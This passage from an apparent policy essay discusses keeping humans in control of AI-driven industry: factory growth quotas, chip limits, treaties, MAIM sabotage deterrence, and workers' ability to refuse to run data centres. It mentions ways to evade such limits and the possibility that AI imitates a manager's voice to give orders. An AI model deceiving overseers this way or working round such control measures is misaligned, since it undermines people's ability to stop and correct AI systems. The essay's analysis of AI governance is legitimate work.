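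Suppose a country starts with 100 robot factories and could double that number every year. After ten years, it would have 102,400 factories. If the human-run plant supplied only enough parts for 100 new factories a year, it would have 1,100. The limit would keep people in control of growth, but industry would end up about 93 times smaller. The country could raise the limit, as long as people could still lower it again.

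Such a large loss of output would create enormous pressure to get around the limit. Factory owners could stockpile parts, buy them on the black market or have AI design a substitute. The limit would work best on a part that is very hard to make, and advanced chips are the obvious choice. Limiting chips would work only until machines could make them without people.

### Treaties and sabotage

A limit that costs this much would need agreement between countries. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that would require countries to move large groups of AI chips to registered sites where others could monitor them. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armies want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of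 continuing in secret.

Agreements about physical infrastructure should be easier to check than promises about software. An inspector can see whether a power plant has a manual switch and whether its crew knows how to use it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents set a narrow precedent for keeping people in control when they agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement included no inspections, and neither country had to give up anything it was using.

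Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying and secret sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres and power plants. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

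They think this standoff already exists, but governments need to keep it stable. Each country should make clear what it would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might carry out some inspections without revealing company secrets. The countries could also set up joint off-switches, which would make sabotage less necessary.

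The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks because a dangerous training run, unlike a missile launch, can look like ordinary business. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and the country it attacked might retaliate. Sabotage would also be much less effective if robots could quickly repair the damage or if the AI ran at thousands of small sites.

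MAIM is also a poor answer to gradual disempowerment. It could deter one country from racing far ahead, but it wouldn't stop several countries from replacing their workers at about the same speed. None of them would look threatening enough to attack, and citizens in all of them could lose their leverage.

### Who is free to refuse

Keeping a few people indispensable wouldn't necessarily keep AI under control, because someone could bribe or threaten them. Suppose a data centre that earns $10 billion a year can't run without five technicians. Its owner could pay each of them $100 million a year and spend only 5% of the centre's revenue. Paying 50,000 workers that much would cost $5 trillion a year. This is partly why Cotra wants the count.

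Withholding labor also becomes harder as more people are able to do the work. If AI needs 50 people and 5,000 can do the job, 4,951 of them have to refuse before it runs short. Training more people in a skill makes society less likely to lose it, but also makes anyone who refuses easier to replace. A government that wants to preserve the skill and keep refusal effective would have to spread the work over many sites that each need their own crew.

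Spreading workers across countries helps because it is harder to threaten people under different police forces. But they also find it harder to organise, and one crew might not know that others are refusing. Unions or professional bodies with members at many sites could help them coordinate.

Workers also need the legal right to refuse. The court order at Samsung kept staff working to maintain safety systems and prevent wafers from spoiling. Many countries also restrict strikes by electricity workers, because a blackout can kill people. These limits are reasonable in ordinary pay disputes, but they also restrict some of the people who could stop AI fastest. A law could keep them and still protect a technician who refused to restart a data centre after a regulator had ordered it to stay off. The technician would need a reliable way to check who had given each order, especially if AI could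 imitate a manager's voice.

### If one country holds back

A country that keeps people in its supply chain may fall behind one that doesn't. How far depends on the measure. If industry could double every year without restrictions, and reserving some steps for people raised the doubling time to 1.1 years, the country would have

2^(10/1.1) ≈ 545

times its original output after ten years, while its rival would have 1,024 times. It would be a little over half the rival's size, which is a serious disadvantage but much less than the 93-fold gap from the strict quota on factories.

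Fear of falling behind could push governments to take large risks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that thinks its rival will accept the larger risk may feel it has to do the same.

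Many of the measures don't need the rival's agreement, though. Installing switches, counting workers and practising manual control would hardly slow growth, so a country could do these things on its own and negotiate only over factory quotas and limits on chips. Manual skills would also help it in a conflict. Ukraine's crews restored power by hand within hours of an attack on their control systems, and a country with nobody left who could do that would be an attractive target.
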